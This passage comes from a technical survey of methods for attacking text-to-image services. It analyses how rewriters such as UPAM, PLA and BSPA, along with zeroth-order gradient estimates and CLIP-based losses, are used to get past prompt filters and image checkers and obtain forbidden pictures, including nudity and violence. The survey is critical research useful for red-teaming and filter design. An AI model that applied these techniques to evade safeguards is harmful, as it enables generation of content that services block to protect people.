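UPAM, the rewriter by Peng and colleagues, consists of the open language model LLaMA and a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training changes only the adapter, so the rewriter keeps LLaMA's command of English. Training has two stages because an untrained rewriter tends to keep the forbidden words, and the service then returns no pictures to learn from. The first stage uses pass/deny feedback to find adapter weights that produce prompts the service accepts. The second uses CLIP to bring the returned pictures closer to the original meaning, and removes the part of each adjustment that would lead back towards refusals.

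Peng and colleagues also tested what the two components contribute. Replacing LLaMA with an untrained network of the same structure, or training all of LLaMA's parameters instead of an adapter, hardly affected how well the pictures matched their descriptions. But both changes made the text much less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 706 to 3,955 with the untrained network and to 2,849 with full training. Knowledge of language apparently made the prompts readable without making them more effective. This is surprising because the untrained network had to learn to write from the service's responses.

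PLA, by Lyu and colleagues, trains only an encoder placed in front of the language model. A fixed text encoder turns the forbidden prompt into an embedding, and a small module compresses and expands it to bring out the sensitive content. The trained encoder starts from a random prompt and receives this content at one of its middle layers. BERT or T5 then takes the encoder's output together with the original prompt and writes the adversarial prompt. An auxiliary model without safeguards draws the picture that the service refuses to produce, and training compares the service's pictures with this one.

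The trained encoder produces a vector that influences what a fixed language model writes. Because the encoder doesn't choose words directly, the language model can change the wording throughout. The vector also carries information about the forbidden prompt, so the meaning doesn't depend entirely on the words the filter checks for.

*BSPA* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a retriever, a model that picks an item from a list by comparing vectors. The list has only 50 words. The retriever picks words that suit a given description, and a separate language model writes a new prompt from the description and one of those words. For the teddy-bear service, the description might be "a child asleep on a sofa" and the word "cuddly".

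To create training data, Tian and colleagues try every word on the list with each description and give the result a score:

$$s = s_{img} - \alpha\, s_{txt} + \beta\, \text{sim}.$$

Here $s_{img}$ is an image filter's score for the picture, $s_{txt}$ is a text filter's score for the prompt, and sim measures how close the new prompt stays to the description. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The retriever learns to predict the best word for each description. The filters run on the tester's side, and training uses the exact gradient of the retriever's own loss. Tian and colleagues describe this as turning zeroth-order optimisation into gradient-based optimisation. In practice, BSPA runs an exhaustive search over 50 words and trains a model to reproduce the results.

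BSPA also solves a somewhat different problem from UPAM and PLA. It starts with ordinary photo captions that no filter would block and tries to turn them into prompts for forbidden pictures of any kind, while UPAM and PLA have to recover the meaning of a particular prompt that the service refused.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

A substitution search that starts from "a teddy bear on a park bench" usually ends with a sentence of the same structure. A rewriter can describe the bear without naming it, as in "Someone has left a child's bedtime companion on the park bench, with its round ears and button eyes." One-for-one swaps can't produce this sentence because it is more than twice as long as the original. A rewriter can also adjust the rest of the sentence to fit a new phrase, whereas a substitution search has to find a replacement that fits the existing wording.

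This is a sound argument about what a rewriter can write, but the published experiments don't isolate the effect of that freedom. Doing so would require training the same rewriter twice, once with full freedom and once limited to replacing words. Peng and colleagues measured how similar each method's prompts were to the originals, which gives some indirect evidence. On an open substitute for DALL·E, the similarity was 0.17 for UPAM and 0.18 for RIATIG, the genetic search described earlier. UPAM succeeded far more often, and greater distance from the original wording can't explain that difference. On substitutes for DALL·E 2 and Imagen, UPAM's prompts were much less similar to the originals than RIATIG's.

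Tian and colleagues object that zeroth-order methods "confine prompts to a restricted subspace". Lyu and colleagues raise nearly the same objection to word substitution, and it applies to methods like their own. Neither group measured the space it criticised.

### Learning across prompts

The argument for training a rewriter is that a substitution search carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. If one search finds that "plush" gets past a filter, the next search, on a different sentence about a teddy bear, has to start from scratch. A trained rewriter stores such patterns in its parameters, so work on early prompts makes later ones easier.

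Gil and colleagues provided early evidence that a model can learn something general from many separate searches, at least for spelling changes. They ran HotFlip on thousands of abusive comments and trained a network to imitate its letter changes. On new comments, the network was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with beam search and needed slightly more changes, an average of 5.05. It also transferred to Google's Perspective, a black-box service that scores comments for toxicity, where 42% of 136 test comments lost their "toxic" label. Human readers judged altered comments toxic almost as often as unaltered ones.

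A direct comparison is less favourable to training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, attacked three text classifiers with both a greedy search and a network trained by the Gumbel-softmax method. For the two classifiers that read whole words, both attacks chose replacements from the same 500 common words, so the search space can't explain why their performance differed. The greedy search succeeded more often, but the trained network needed far fewer runs of the classifier. For a 326-word review with five replacements, the search needs roughly 2,800 runs, while the network can propose its changes without any.

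Peng and colleagues tested UPAM on captions it hadn't seen in training, and it did much better than the substitution methods. But those captions came from the same ten classes as the training data, so a rewriter could do well by learning one good way to describe each class and leaving the rest of the caption mostly alone. A list of ten phrases might do about as well. The paper doesn't report a test on a new class, which would show whether the rewriter had learned anything about getting past filters in general.

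In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues removed the adapter and optimised the input to LLaMA separately for each prompt, so nothing carried over from one to the next. On the DALL·E substitute, a retrieval model matched the returned picture to the right description, out of 100, for an average of 7.3 of ten prompts, compared with 38% of new captions for the trained rewriter. RIATIG's results were nearly the same in both experiments, at about 8%, which suggests that the prompts were similarly difficult. The samples of ten were small, but Yang and colleagues also found that working on one prompt at a time succeeds more often than applying a trained model. UPAM's lead over RIATIG therefore doesn't depend on learning across prompts.

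The same two experiments limit the claim that a rewriter needs no fresh search. UPAM took about five seconds per prompt after training, but almost six minutes when it had to optimise each prompt separately. The PLA paper describes no split between training and test prompts in its main experiments, so it is unclear whether one trained encoder can serve many prompts or whether each prompt needs its own training.

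### Both safeguards at once

A search aimed only at the prompt filter can find prompts that pass it but produce images the image checker then withholds. UPAM and PLA train on responses from the complete service, so a refusal by either safeguard counts as a failure. Peng et al. and Lyu et al. tested these methods with both safeguards in place and reported that they did much better than substitution methods. These tests therefore measured the ability to get past both safeguards, at least for word-list filters and the image checkers they used.

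It isn't clear that the ability to handle both safeguards comes from having a trained rewriter. SneakyPrompt only replaces words, yet its penalty for refusals already covers both. A genetic search could do the same by ranking refused prompts lowest. Peng and colleagues are right that many earlier methods ignored the image checker, but that was a choice of objective, and a substitution search can use one that includes the checker.

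BSPA doesn't support this part of the case. Its score rises when the image filter recognises forbidden content, and Tian and colleagues count a picture as a success when the filter flags it. A service with a working image checker would not show the user that picture. By this measure, BSPA succeeded on 19.3% of prompts, while the same language model without a retrieved word succeeded on 7.7%. The improvement could come from the trained retriever or from having a list of suggestive words. Testing words drawn at random from the list would have distinguished between these explanations.

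BSPA better demonstrates the value of producing prompts in bulk. Tian and colleagues generated more than 12,000 and used some of them to train a new text filter. It blocked 82.5% of a separate set of BSPA prompts, compared with 16.2% for an existing open-source filter. The improvement is much larger than the one Jin and colleagues got from adding TextFooler's results to BERT's training data, but the tests were different. Jin and colleagues attacked the retrained model again, while Tian and colleagues tested their filter on prompts generated before it existed.

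## Estimating a gradient from queries alone

Zeroth-order estimation guides a rewriter's training when the service doesn't expose its gradient. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) traces the method to work from the 1950s and 1980s, long before image generators.

### One number at a time

Take a loss with only two adjustable numbers:

$$L(a,b) = (a-1)^2 + 2(b+0.5)^2.$$

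A search starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 1.5. Calculus gives the gradient there as (−2, 2), so we can check an estimate against it. The tester can't see the formula and can only ask for the loss at a chosen point.

The tester first moves $a$ by 0.1 in each direction. The loss is 1.31 at (0.1, 0) and 1.71 at (−0.1, 0). The difference is −0.40 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is −2. Doing the same with $b$ gives 1.72 and 1.32, and a slope of 2. In general, if $x$ is the current point, $c$ is the step size and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the estimate for the $i$th number is

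$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + c\,e_i) - L(x - c\,e_i)}{2c}.$$

The tester could save queries by comparing the loss after each forward step with the starting loss of 1.5, but this gives an inaccurate gradient estimate of (−1.9, 2.2). The error comes from the curvature of the loss, which shifts the forward and backward losses by the same amount. Subtracting one loss from the other removes this shift, completely in this example and mostly in others.

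A smaller step reduces the error from curvature but amplifies noise. If each measured loss is typically off by 0.02, the estimated slope is off by about 0.14 with a step of 0.1, and by about 14 with a step of 0.001, which is enough to hide a slope of 2. Searches with noisy measurements therefore usually start with a fairly large step and shrink it slowly. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) reports that in most cases their error after $k$ rounds shrinks at best in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$, compared with $k^{-1/2}$ for searches that measure the gradient directly. Making the error ten times smaller then takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 100.

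In 2017, Chen and colleagues used the two-sided difference to attack image classifiers with a method called ZOO. As Berger and colleagues describe it, ZOO raises and lowers one pixel value at a time and adjusts the image as it goes. Measuring the whole gradient first would take more than half a million queries for a colour image 299 pixels square, because the image has 268,203 values and each needs two queries.

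### All the numbers at once

Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, proposed changing every number at the same time. The method is usually known as SPSA. It draws a random vector $\Delta$, often with every entry equal to 1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + c\,\Delta) - L(x - c\,\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}.$$

The numerator is the same for every $i$, so two queries give an estimate of the whole gradient, however many entries it has.

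In the example, the two possible directions give very different estimates. Reversing a direction doesn't change the estimate, so (−1, 1) counts as the same direction as (1, −1).

| Direction | Loss one step forward | Loss one step back | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.13 | 1.93 | (−4, 4) |
| (1, 1) | 1.53 | 1.53 | (0, 0) |

Neither estimate is correct, but their mean is (−2, 2), the true gradient. For a small step, the difference between the two losses is about $2c$ times the dot product of $\Delta$ and the gradient $g$. With entries of 1 and −1, dividing by $\Delta_i$ is the same as multiplying by it, so

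$$\hat g_i \approx g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j\,\Delta_j \Delta_i.$$

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is error from all the other numbers. Each product $\Delta_j\Delta_i$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the error averages out to zero over many directions, but for any single direction it can be much larger than the first term.

The choice of random vector matters because the formula divides by its entries. An entry of 0.001 would multiply the interference from the other numbers by a thousand. Peng and colleagues, whose rewriter UPAM uses this estimator, therefore require a distribution whose inverse doesn't grow out of control. Random signs qualify and the normal distribution does not. A version for normally distributed directions, which Berger and colleagues give, multiplies by the direction instead:

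$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + c\,u_k) - L(x)}{c}\,u_k.$$

SPSA has worked well on physical problems where each measurement is slow. In one of Spall's examples, a program located buried objects from electrical measurements at the surface. SPSA took about four minutes on a 1990s computer, while measuring one number at a time would have taken six to seven hours. In another project, which adjusted the timing of traffic signals across a city, changing all the signals together cut the estimated time to find a good schedule from years or decades to several months.

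### What one random direction is worth

The cosine between a random direction and the true gradient measures how much of each move is useful. In the two-number example, the squared cosine is 1 for (1, −1) and 0 for (1, 1), an average of 1/2. For $d$ numbers the average is $1/d$, and the proof is short. A vector $\Delta$ of random signs has length $\sqrt d$, so

$$\cos^2(\Delta, g) = \frac{(\Delta\cdot g)^2}{d\,\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

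Expanding $(\Delta\cdot g)^2$ gives terms of the form $g_i g_j \Delta_i\Delta_j$. When $i \neq j$, the term averages to zero because the two signs are independent. When $i = j$, $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ is 1 and the term is $g_i^2$. The average of $(\Delta\cdot g)^2$ is therefore the sum of the $g_i^2$, which is $\lVert g\rVert^2$, and dividing by $d\lVert g\rVert^2$ gives $1/d$.

Suppose the loss is a perfectly round bowl in $d$ dimensions. An exact gradient gives the direction to the bottom, so one step of the right length reaches it. The best possible step along a random direction removes, on average, only $1/d$ of the remaining loss. After $d$ such steps and $2d$ queries, about 37% of the loss is left. Measuring each component of the gradient separately also takes $2d$ queries, but a single step then reaches the bottom, so SPSA saves no queries on this bowl.

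Spall nevertheless states that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA matches the accuracy of the one-at-a-time method after the same number of rounds, with only $1/d$ of the measurements. The two results concern different stages of a search. Near the minimum, the gradient and the interference between numbers are both almost zero, so measurement noise is the main source of error for both methods. Far from the minimum, the interference dominates. Spall warns that the saving disappears if SPSA needs enough extra rounds, and that theory about very long searches may not apply to short ones. The second warning matters for a tester who pays for each picture, because their search is likely to be short.

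Prompt rewriters have a very large $d$. A LoRA adapter keeps a model's weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each one it adapts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 entries in total. An adapter for two matrices in each of 32 layers, a plausible size for a small language model, therefore has about 4.2 million parameters. The typical cosine between one random direction and the gradient is then about 1/2,048, an angle of 89.97 degrees. Averaging $n$ directions raises the squared cosine to roughly $n/d$ while $n$ is much smaller than $d$. Even a cosine of 0.1 would take about 42,000 directions, or 84,000 loss measurements, for every update.

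The usual reply comes from MeZO, a method that Malladi and colleagues published in 2023 for fine-tuning language models without backward passes. They argue that progress depends on an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably. Suppose only ten of a million parameters affect the loss, which forms a round bowl in those ten. A random step also moves the other 999,990, but that doesn't change the loss. With a well-chosen step size, each step removes about a tenth of the remaining loss, even though the squared cosine between the step and the gradient over all the parameters can be tiny. When most directions are flat, the angle to the gradient therefore makes the problem look harder than it is.

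*RoZO* (Song and Li, 2026) applies zeroth-order fine-tuning to low-rank adapters for language models available only as black boxes. How well this works depends on the loss. A pre-trained model that needs only a slight adjustment may well have few directions that matter. A rewriter that must learn which descriptions get past a safeguard may have more, and its loss may jump instead of curving gently.

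UPAM's tests only partly fit the reply. Training all of LLaMA must have meant adjusting hundreds of times as many parameters as training the adapter, yet the pictures matched their descriptions about equally well. A low effective dimension would explain that, but the argument for one relies on pre-training having already taught the network most of what it needs, and the untrained network that Peng and colleagues put in LLaMA's place did about as well too. Either the task was simple enough for almost any rewriter to learn, or the result depended less on an accurate gradient than the method's description suggests.

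### Reusing earlier estimates

Since the interference averages out over several directions, a search can improve its estimates by keeping some of each earlier step. UPAM does this with a correction that Peng and colleagues take from BlackVIP, a 2023 method for adapting image models that the user can only query. The search first looks ahead to where the old step would take it, and estimates the gradient there. If $m$ is the last step, $\mu$ the share of it to keep and $\eta$ the learning rate, the new step is

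$$m_{\text{new}} = \mu\,m - \eta\,\hat g(x + \mu\,m).$$

(UPAM's printed formula looks ahead by adding the old gradient, although its update subtracts gradients. The version here uses consistent signs.)

On the two-number loss, suppose the first direction is (1, −1), the second is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The first estimate, (−4, 4), moves the search to (0.4, −0.4) and lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0.38. If the search doesn't reuse this step, the second direction gives an estimate of (−0.8, −0.8), and the next step lowers the loss only to 0.34. If it keeps half of the step, it estimates the gradient at (0.6, −0.6), where that half step leads, and gets (−1.2, −1.2). The combined step, (0.32, −0.08), moves the search to (0.72, −0.48) and lowers the loss to 0.08.

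The example is lucky because the first direction happened to point along the true gradient. If (1, 1) had come first, the estimate would have been zero, with nothing to reuse. Keeping 90% of the old step each time reduces random errors about as much as averaging 19 separate estimates. This is useful and requires no extra queries, but the gain is small compared with millions of parameters.

### Moving through word vectors

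All these formulas assume that the tester can evaluate the loss at any nearby point, which isn't true of text. DiscreteZOO, an attack on text classifiers by Berger and colleagues, therefore uses only points that correspond to real words. It relies on a public set of word vectors because the target's are hidden, and assumes that a smooth transformation connects the two spaces, so that neighbours in one are roughly neighbours in the other.

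DiscreteZOO replaces a word with several of its neighbours and measures the loss for each. For each neighbour, it divides the change in the loss by the distance between the two words' vectors to get a slope in that direction. It multiplies each slope by its direction, averages the results, and uses the average to move the original word's vector. The new vector usually falls between words, so DiscreteZOO chooses the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

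For example, suppose "teddy" is at (0.9, 0.1) with a loss of 0.80, "plush" is at (0.8, 0.3) with a loss of 0.70, and "cushion" is at (0.5, 0.7) with a loss of 0.50. Moving from "teddy" to "plush" lowers the loss by 0.10 over a distance of 0.22, and moving from "teddy" to "cushion" lowers it by 0.30 over a distance of 0.72. Averaging the gradient estimates from these two moves gives about (0.22, −0.37). Subtracting this from the position of "teddy" gives (0.68, 0.47). If the nearest word in the vocabulary is "cloth" at (0.7, 0.5), the search moves to "cloth", which it hadn't tried before.

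The method tries "cloth" because of a prediction, whereas a substitution search that tests every neighbour doesn't need one. DiscreteZOO stops as soon as a sampled neighbour fools the classifier and rejects any snap that makes the result worse, so it can succeed without using its gradient estimate. In Berger and colleagues' tests, the estimates added little to simpler searches.

### Adjusting the probability of each swap

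A tester can also leave the words alone and adjust the probability of each replacement. Suppose a program writes "plush" with probability $q$ and "teddy" otherwise, and the loss is 0.6 with "plush" and 0.9 with "teddy". The expected loss is

$$J(q) = 0.6\,q + 0.9\,(1 - q).$$

The expected loss changes smoothly with $q$, even though every prompt the program writes consists of ordinary words. Its slope is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so raising the probability of "plush" lowers it.

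The policy-gradient estimator, the standard tool in reinforcement learning, estimates this slope from randomly drawn prompts. It multiplies each measured loss by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen word's probability changes with $q$. When $q$ is 0.2, a draw of "plush" gives 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a draw of "teddy" gives −0.9/0.8 = −1.125. "Plush" is drawn a fifth of the time, so the average is −0.3, which equals the true slope. Subtracting a typical loss before multiplying leaves the average unchanged and makes the individual estimates vary less. With the expected loss of 0.84 subtracted, they become −1.2 and −0.075. SneakyPrompt's reinforcement learning uses the same principle, with a reward in place of a loss.

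Qiu, Xie and Yan (2025), in *Zeroth-order Optimization Is Secretly Single-step Policy Optimization*, find that zeroth-order optimisation with finite differences is equivalent to a particular kind of policy optimisation. The link is easy to check for random-direction estimates with normally distributed directions. Suppose a program draws its parameters from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and standard deviation $c$, and gets the point $x + cu$. The gradient of that point's log probability density with respect to $x$ is $u/c$. Multiplying this by $L(x + cu) - L(x)$ gives the random-direction formula. SneakyPrompt's agent and a rewriter trained with random-direction estimates therefore both learn from the results of randomly varied attempts, but they differ in what they adjust and how they draw their samples.

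Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffZOO*, adjust swap probabilities with finite differences instead. Each word in the starting prompt has a number $z_i$, the probability of replacing it, and a set of weights that determine which candidate takes its place. DiffZOO draws complete prompts from these numbers, and the loss depends on a classifier's judgement of the resulting pictures. The preprint estimates the gradient for each $z_i$ as

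$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{L(z_i + \delta_k) - L(z_i - \delta_k)}{2\,\delta_k},$$

where each $\delta_k$ is 0.00001 times a draw from the standard normal distribution. It uses the same form for the candidate weights.

A step this small suits a smooth, noiseless loss, but here $L$ is the loss of a randomly drawn prompt. The preprint doesn't specify whether the two evaluations share their random draws, and the formula has a problem either way.

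If the two prompts share their random draws, a single random number between 0 and 1 determines whether each prompt contains "plush" or "teddy". With probabilities of 0.20001 and 0.19999, the prompts differ only when that number falls in the gap between them, which happens on average once in 50,000 draws. In the other draws the prompts are identical, and if the image generator's noise is also the same, the estimate is exactly zero. When the prompts do differ, dividing the difference of −0.3 by 0.00002 gives an estimate of −15,000. The average over all the draws is −0.3, the correct slope, but a tester would usually see only zeros.

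Drawing the two prompts separately is worse. They then differ by chance about a third of the time, and each time they do, the estimate is either 15,000 or −15,000. The estimates still average to the correct slope of −0.3, but finding it to within about 0.1 would take some seven billion repetitions. Fresh noise in the image generator adds more error, because even two pictures from the same prompt might differ in loss by 0.02, which becomes 1,000 after the division.

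The step also doesn't need to be tiny, because the expected loss is linear in each replacement probability when the others are fixed. A large step therefore gives the same slope as a small one, with much less noise. The largest possible step changes the probability from 0 to 1. For a single word with a single candidate, this means testing "plush" once and "teddy" once, as a substitution search does.

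DiffZOO updates its numbers with Adam, a common rule that scales each update relative to the recent size of the estimates. Adam would stop an estimate of 15,000 from causing an enormous jump, but it can't recover information lost in the noise. If the estimates are mostly noise, the probabilities change at random. The search could still succeed, since DiffZOO draws new prompts after every update and stops when one works. In tests on Stable Diffusion, it did better on average than a version that chose replacements at random, which is some evidence that its updates helped. The objection applies to the estimator as printed in the preprint. Code that used a much larger step, or many draws for each loss, would behave differently.

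### Adjusting a rewriter's parameters

The remaining option is to adjust the parameters of a model that writes the prompt. With SPSA, the tester adds a random change to all the parameters and measures the average loss for the prompts the altered model writes. The tester then subtracts the same change from the original parameters, measures again and compares the two averages. This requires neither word vectors for the service's vocabulary nor a list of candidates.

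The step size now has to be large enough to change the words. In the earlier example, the rewriter switches from "cushion" to "plush" once the score for "plush" rises by more than 0.10. Suppose "cushion" has a loss of 0.9 and "plush" a loss of 0.6. Raising or lowering the score for "plush" by 0.05 produces "cushion" both times, so the estimated slope is zero. Raising it by 0.15 produces "plush" and lowering it by 0.15 produces "cushion", so the estimate is (0.6 − 0.9)/0.3 = −1.

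The true slope at the starting point is zero, because a slight change in the score doesn't change the prompt. The estimate of −1 is useful because it describes a smoothed version of the loss, which slopes towards the jump. Any random-direction estimate with a fixed step size smooths the loss in this way, by averaging it over a neighbourhood. A larger neighbourhood includes more jumps but averages them, so the estimate may combine changes that don't work together. A smaller neighbourhood leaves long flat stretches, where any difference between two measured losses comes from the image generator's noise.

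A rewriter that draws its words at random makes the expected loss smooth, as swap probabilities do, but adds noise. Averaging over many starting prompts also helps. Both remedies require more queries, and neither works if every prompt gets the same response.

### When every request fails

With pass/deny feedback, the estimate is $(1 - 1)/2c = 0$ whenever both altered rewriters fail, and it is also zero when both succeed. Making the step smaller doesn't help, and averaging many such estimates still gives zero. The estimate is informative only when the two rewriters fall on opposite sides of the boundary between "pass" and "deny".

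The first stage of UPAM's training looks for that boundary by testing points on a sphere around the current parameters. For example, suppose there are two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a hidden rule gives "pass" when $a + b$ is more than 0.9 and "deny" otherwise. The search starts at (0, 0). Eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 0.5 all fail, because their largest sum is 0.71. On a circle of radius 1, (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) pass and the other five fail.

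The estimator ignores the successes and averages the directions that failed, with their signs reversed. If $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the directions tested and $\Phi_n$ is −1 for a failure and 0 for a success, it is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi_n\,z_n.$$

Here it gives about (0.21, 0.21). The rule depends only on $a + b$, so the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction (1, 1), which is also the direction of the estimate. On the smaller circle, the eight failures cancel and the estimate is zero. Randomly chosen directions don't cancel exactly, so if they all failed, the formula would return a meaningless direction. Peng and colleagues therefore enlarge the sphere until it contains both successes and failures before using the estimate. Without this stage, 0.22% of UPAM's pictures matched the right description, compared with 38.4% for the full method.

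High dimensionality is a problem here too. A random point on a sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions typically lies only $r/\sqrt d$ from the centre along any given direction. With 4.2 million parameters and a flat boundary, the radius would have to be about 2,000 times the distance to the boundary for a sixth of the points to cross it. Such a large change could easily make the rewriter produce garbled prompts, which may pass a word filter simply because they no longer contain the listed words. The tester would learn little from these successes about how to pass the filter while keeping the prompt's meaning.

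Peng and colleagues give a related reason for not stopping deep inside the "pass" region, where the pictures may be entirely innocent. After the first success, they shrink the sphere and move back towards the boundary. This step modestly raised the share of matching pictures, from 35.8% to 38.4%.

To keep its second stage from drifting back towards refusals, UPAM uses the boundary estimate $\hat g_b$ to correct $\hat g_c$, the gradient estimated from the content of the pictures:

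$$\hat g = \hat g_c - \frac{\hat g_b\cdot \hat g_c}{\lVert \hat g_b\rVert^2}\,\hat g_b.$$

If the content estimate is (3, 1) and the boundary direction is (1, 1), the part to remove is (2, 2). The remainder, (1, −1), runs along the boundary. When Peng and colleagues left out this correction, the share of matching pictures fell from 38.4% to 33.8%, and the prompts' similarity to the originals rose from 0.17 to 0.35.

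These changes are hard to explain if both estimates were nearly random. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles, so subtracting the shared part would hardly change the update. The drop of under five points in matching pictures might partly reflect variation between training runs, but the doubling in text similarity is harder to attribute to chance. The boundary estimates probably contained some information, which would be consistent with an effective dimension far below the number of parameters.

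## Image-text similarity as the training signal

UPAM and PLA both estimate gradients from a loss computed with CLIP, which scores how well each returned image matches what the tester wanted to see. Their rewriters can therefore learn only from differences that CLIP detects between images.

### How CLIP learned to compare

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, giving $N^2$ possible picture-caption pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$ (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023).

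Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a temperature that controls how sharply the model distinguishes between scores. The loss, which *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) describes as symmetric cross-entropy, is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

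The first fraction is the probability that CLIP matches picture $i$ with its own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it matches caption $i$ with its own picture.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the picture of a teddy bear has cosines of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with one about a kite and 0.10 with one about a pizza. With a temperature of 0.1, the first fraction is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2 + e^1)$, or about 67%. If all three cosines were 0.10 higher, the fraction would be the same. Training therefore only requires the right pairing to score higher than the wrong ones, and doesn't give a cosine of 0.30 a fixed meaning.

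A tester doesn't need the cosine to have a fixed meaning, because a zeroth-order estimate depends on differences between losses. The second fraction in CLIP's loss trains the model for the tester's task of deciding which of several pictures best fits one text. No part of the loss compares two pictures with each other, so the cosine between two pictures is a by-product of training CLIP to match pictures with texts. It still proved at least as useful to PLA as the cosine between picture and text.

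### Two terms

Peng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues use the same loss under different names. For an original prompt $p$, a target picture $I_t$ that shows what the prompt describes, and a returned picture $I$, it is

$$L = \big[1 - \cos(E_{txt}(p),\, E_{img}(I))\big] + \big[1 - \cos(E_{img}(I_t),\, E_{img}(I))\big].$$

The first bracket is the text term and the second is the image term. Both have the same weight.

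An example shows why a tester might want both. Suppose CLIP's vectors have three coordinates, with the prompt "a teddy bear" at (1, 0, 0) and the target picture at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first coordinate might stand for the bear, the second for its brown plush and the third for a cartoon style, though the coordinates of real CLIP vectors don't have such clear meanings. The service returns one picture at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and another at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48).

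| Returned picture | Text term | Image term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.4 | 0.128 | 0.528 |

All the vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product. The prompt mentions neither plush nor cartoons, and the text term is the same for both pictures. If these pictures came from two slightly different versions of a rewriter, the text term alone would give an estimated gradient of zero. The image term shows that the second version came closer.

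The two terms amount to a single target. For vectors of length 1, with $t$ for the prompt, $u$ for the target picture and $v$ for the returned picture, the loss is

$$L = 2 - (t + u)\cdot v,$$

which is smallest when $v$ points halfway between the prompt and the target picture. In the example, that direction is about (0.89, 0.45, 0), where the loss is 0.21. An exact copy of the target picture has a loss of 0.4. So the loss doesn't ask for a copy, and a picture that expresses the prompt more plainly than the target does can score better, if the generator is able to draw one.

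Substitution methods already use each of these terms separately. SneakyPrompt's reward compares the returned picture with the original prompt, and RIATIG's search compares it with a target picture. A genetic search could rank its prompts by the sum of the two without a rewriter. If the second term accounts for part of PLA's advantage over SneakyPrompt, that part comes from the signal, and a word-substitution search could gain it too.

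### Where the target picture comes from

PLA takes its target pictures from an auxiliary model without safeguards, which is version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion in the main experiments. The service under test can't supply them because it refuses the original prompt. In the setting that Lyu and colleagues study, it returns a black image, and comparing other pictures with that image would give a rewriter no information about the content of the original prompt.

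The tester therefore has a picture of the forbidden content before the attack begins. Someone who only wanted such a picture would not need the attack, but it is still useful to a tester who wants to know whether a particular service can produce the content, or to a misuser who wants a better generator's image quality.

In the algorithm in Lyu and colleagues' supplement, the auxiliary model generates a new target picture every round. If it starts from fresh noise each time, the bear may be on the left in one target and on the right in the next. Over many rounds these differences should average out, so that the image term rewards what the targets have in common. Within a single round they can distort the estimate, because the rewriter is rewarded for matching a detail that will be gone in the next round.

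Peng and colleagues didn't need an auxiliary model, because each of their captions came with a photograph that could serve as the target. This is convenient for an experiment on subjects such as pizzas and kites, where the photograph shows the scene its caption describes. Someone testing a real service would face another source of error, because an auxiliary model may misread the prompt and give the rewriter the wrong target.

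### What each term contributes

Lyu and colleagues trained PLA with each loss term removed in turn. The target was SLD, which steers images away from harmful concepts during generation, and T5 generated the prompts. The results for the complete loss match those in their main tables for Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, so this experiment evidently used that checker too.

| Loss | Violence, ASR-4 | Violence, ASR-1 | Nudity, ASR-4 | Nudity, ASR-1 |
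|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 93.3% | 79.6% | 93.4% | 75.6% |
| Without the text term | 81.0% | 54.6% | 83.0% | 51.1% |
| Without the image term | 79.3% | 47.9% | 74.7% | 44.9% |

With either term alone, roughly three-quarters of the prompts or more succeed at least once in four pictures. Adding the other term mainly makes the prompts more reliable. Removing the image term lowers ASR-1 by about 31 points on both sets of prompts, but lowers ASR-4 by only 14 and 19 points.

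Lyu and colleagues conclude that the image term matters more, and suggest that target pictures may contain more sensitive information than the prompts. The nudity results support this conclusion, since the two single-term versions differ by more than eight points in ASR-4. The violence results provide little support, because the ASR-4 gap is only 1.7 points, and one prompt in that 30-prompt set accounts for 3.3 points.

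The image term might also matter more simply because it varies more. Suppose cosines between pictures and a prompt ranged from 0.20 to 0.30, and cosines between pictures and a target picture ranged from 0.50 to 0.90. The image term would then have four times the range, and with equal weights it would dominate most of the differences the estimate depends on. Neither group reports testing other weights.

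The ablation may also have slowed training, because removing a term usually makes the differences in the loss smaller, which shrinks the estimated gradient and shortens every training step. Lyu and colleagues found that PLA's success depends strongly on the learning rate, but they don't mention adjusting it for the ablation. Some of the drop may therefore come from slower training rather than missing information. A simple check would have been to double the weight of the remaining term.

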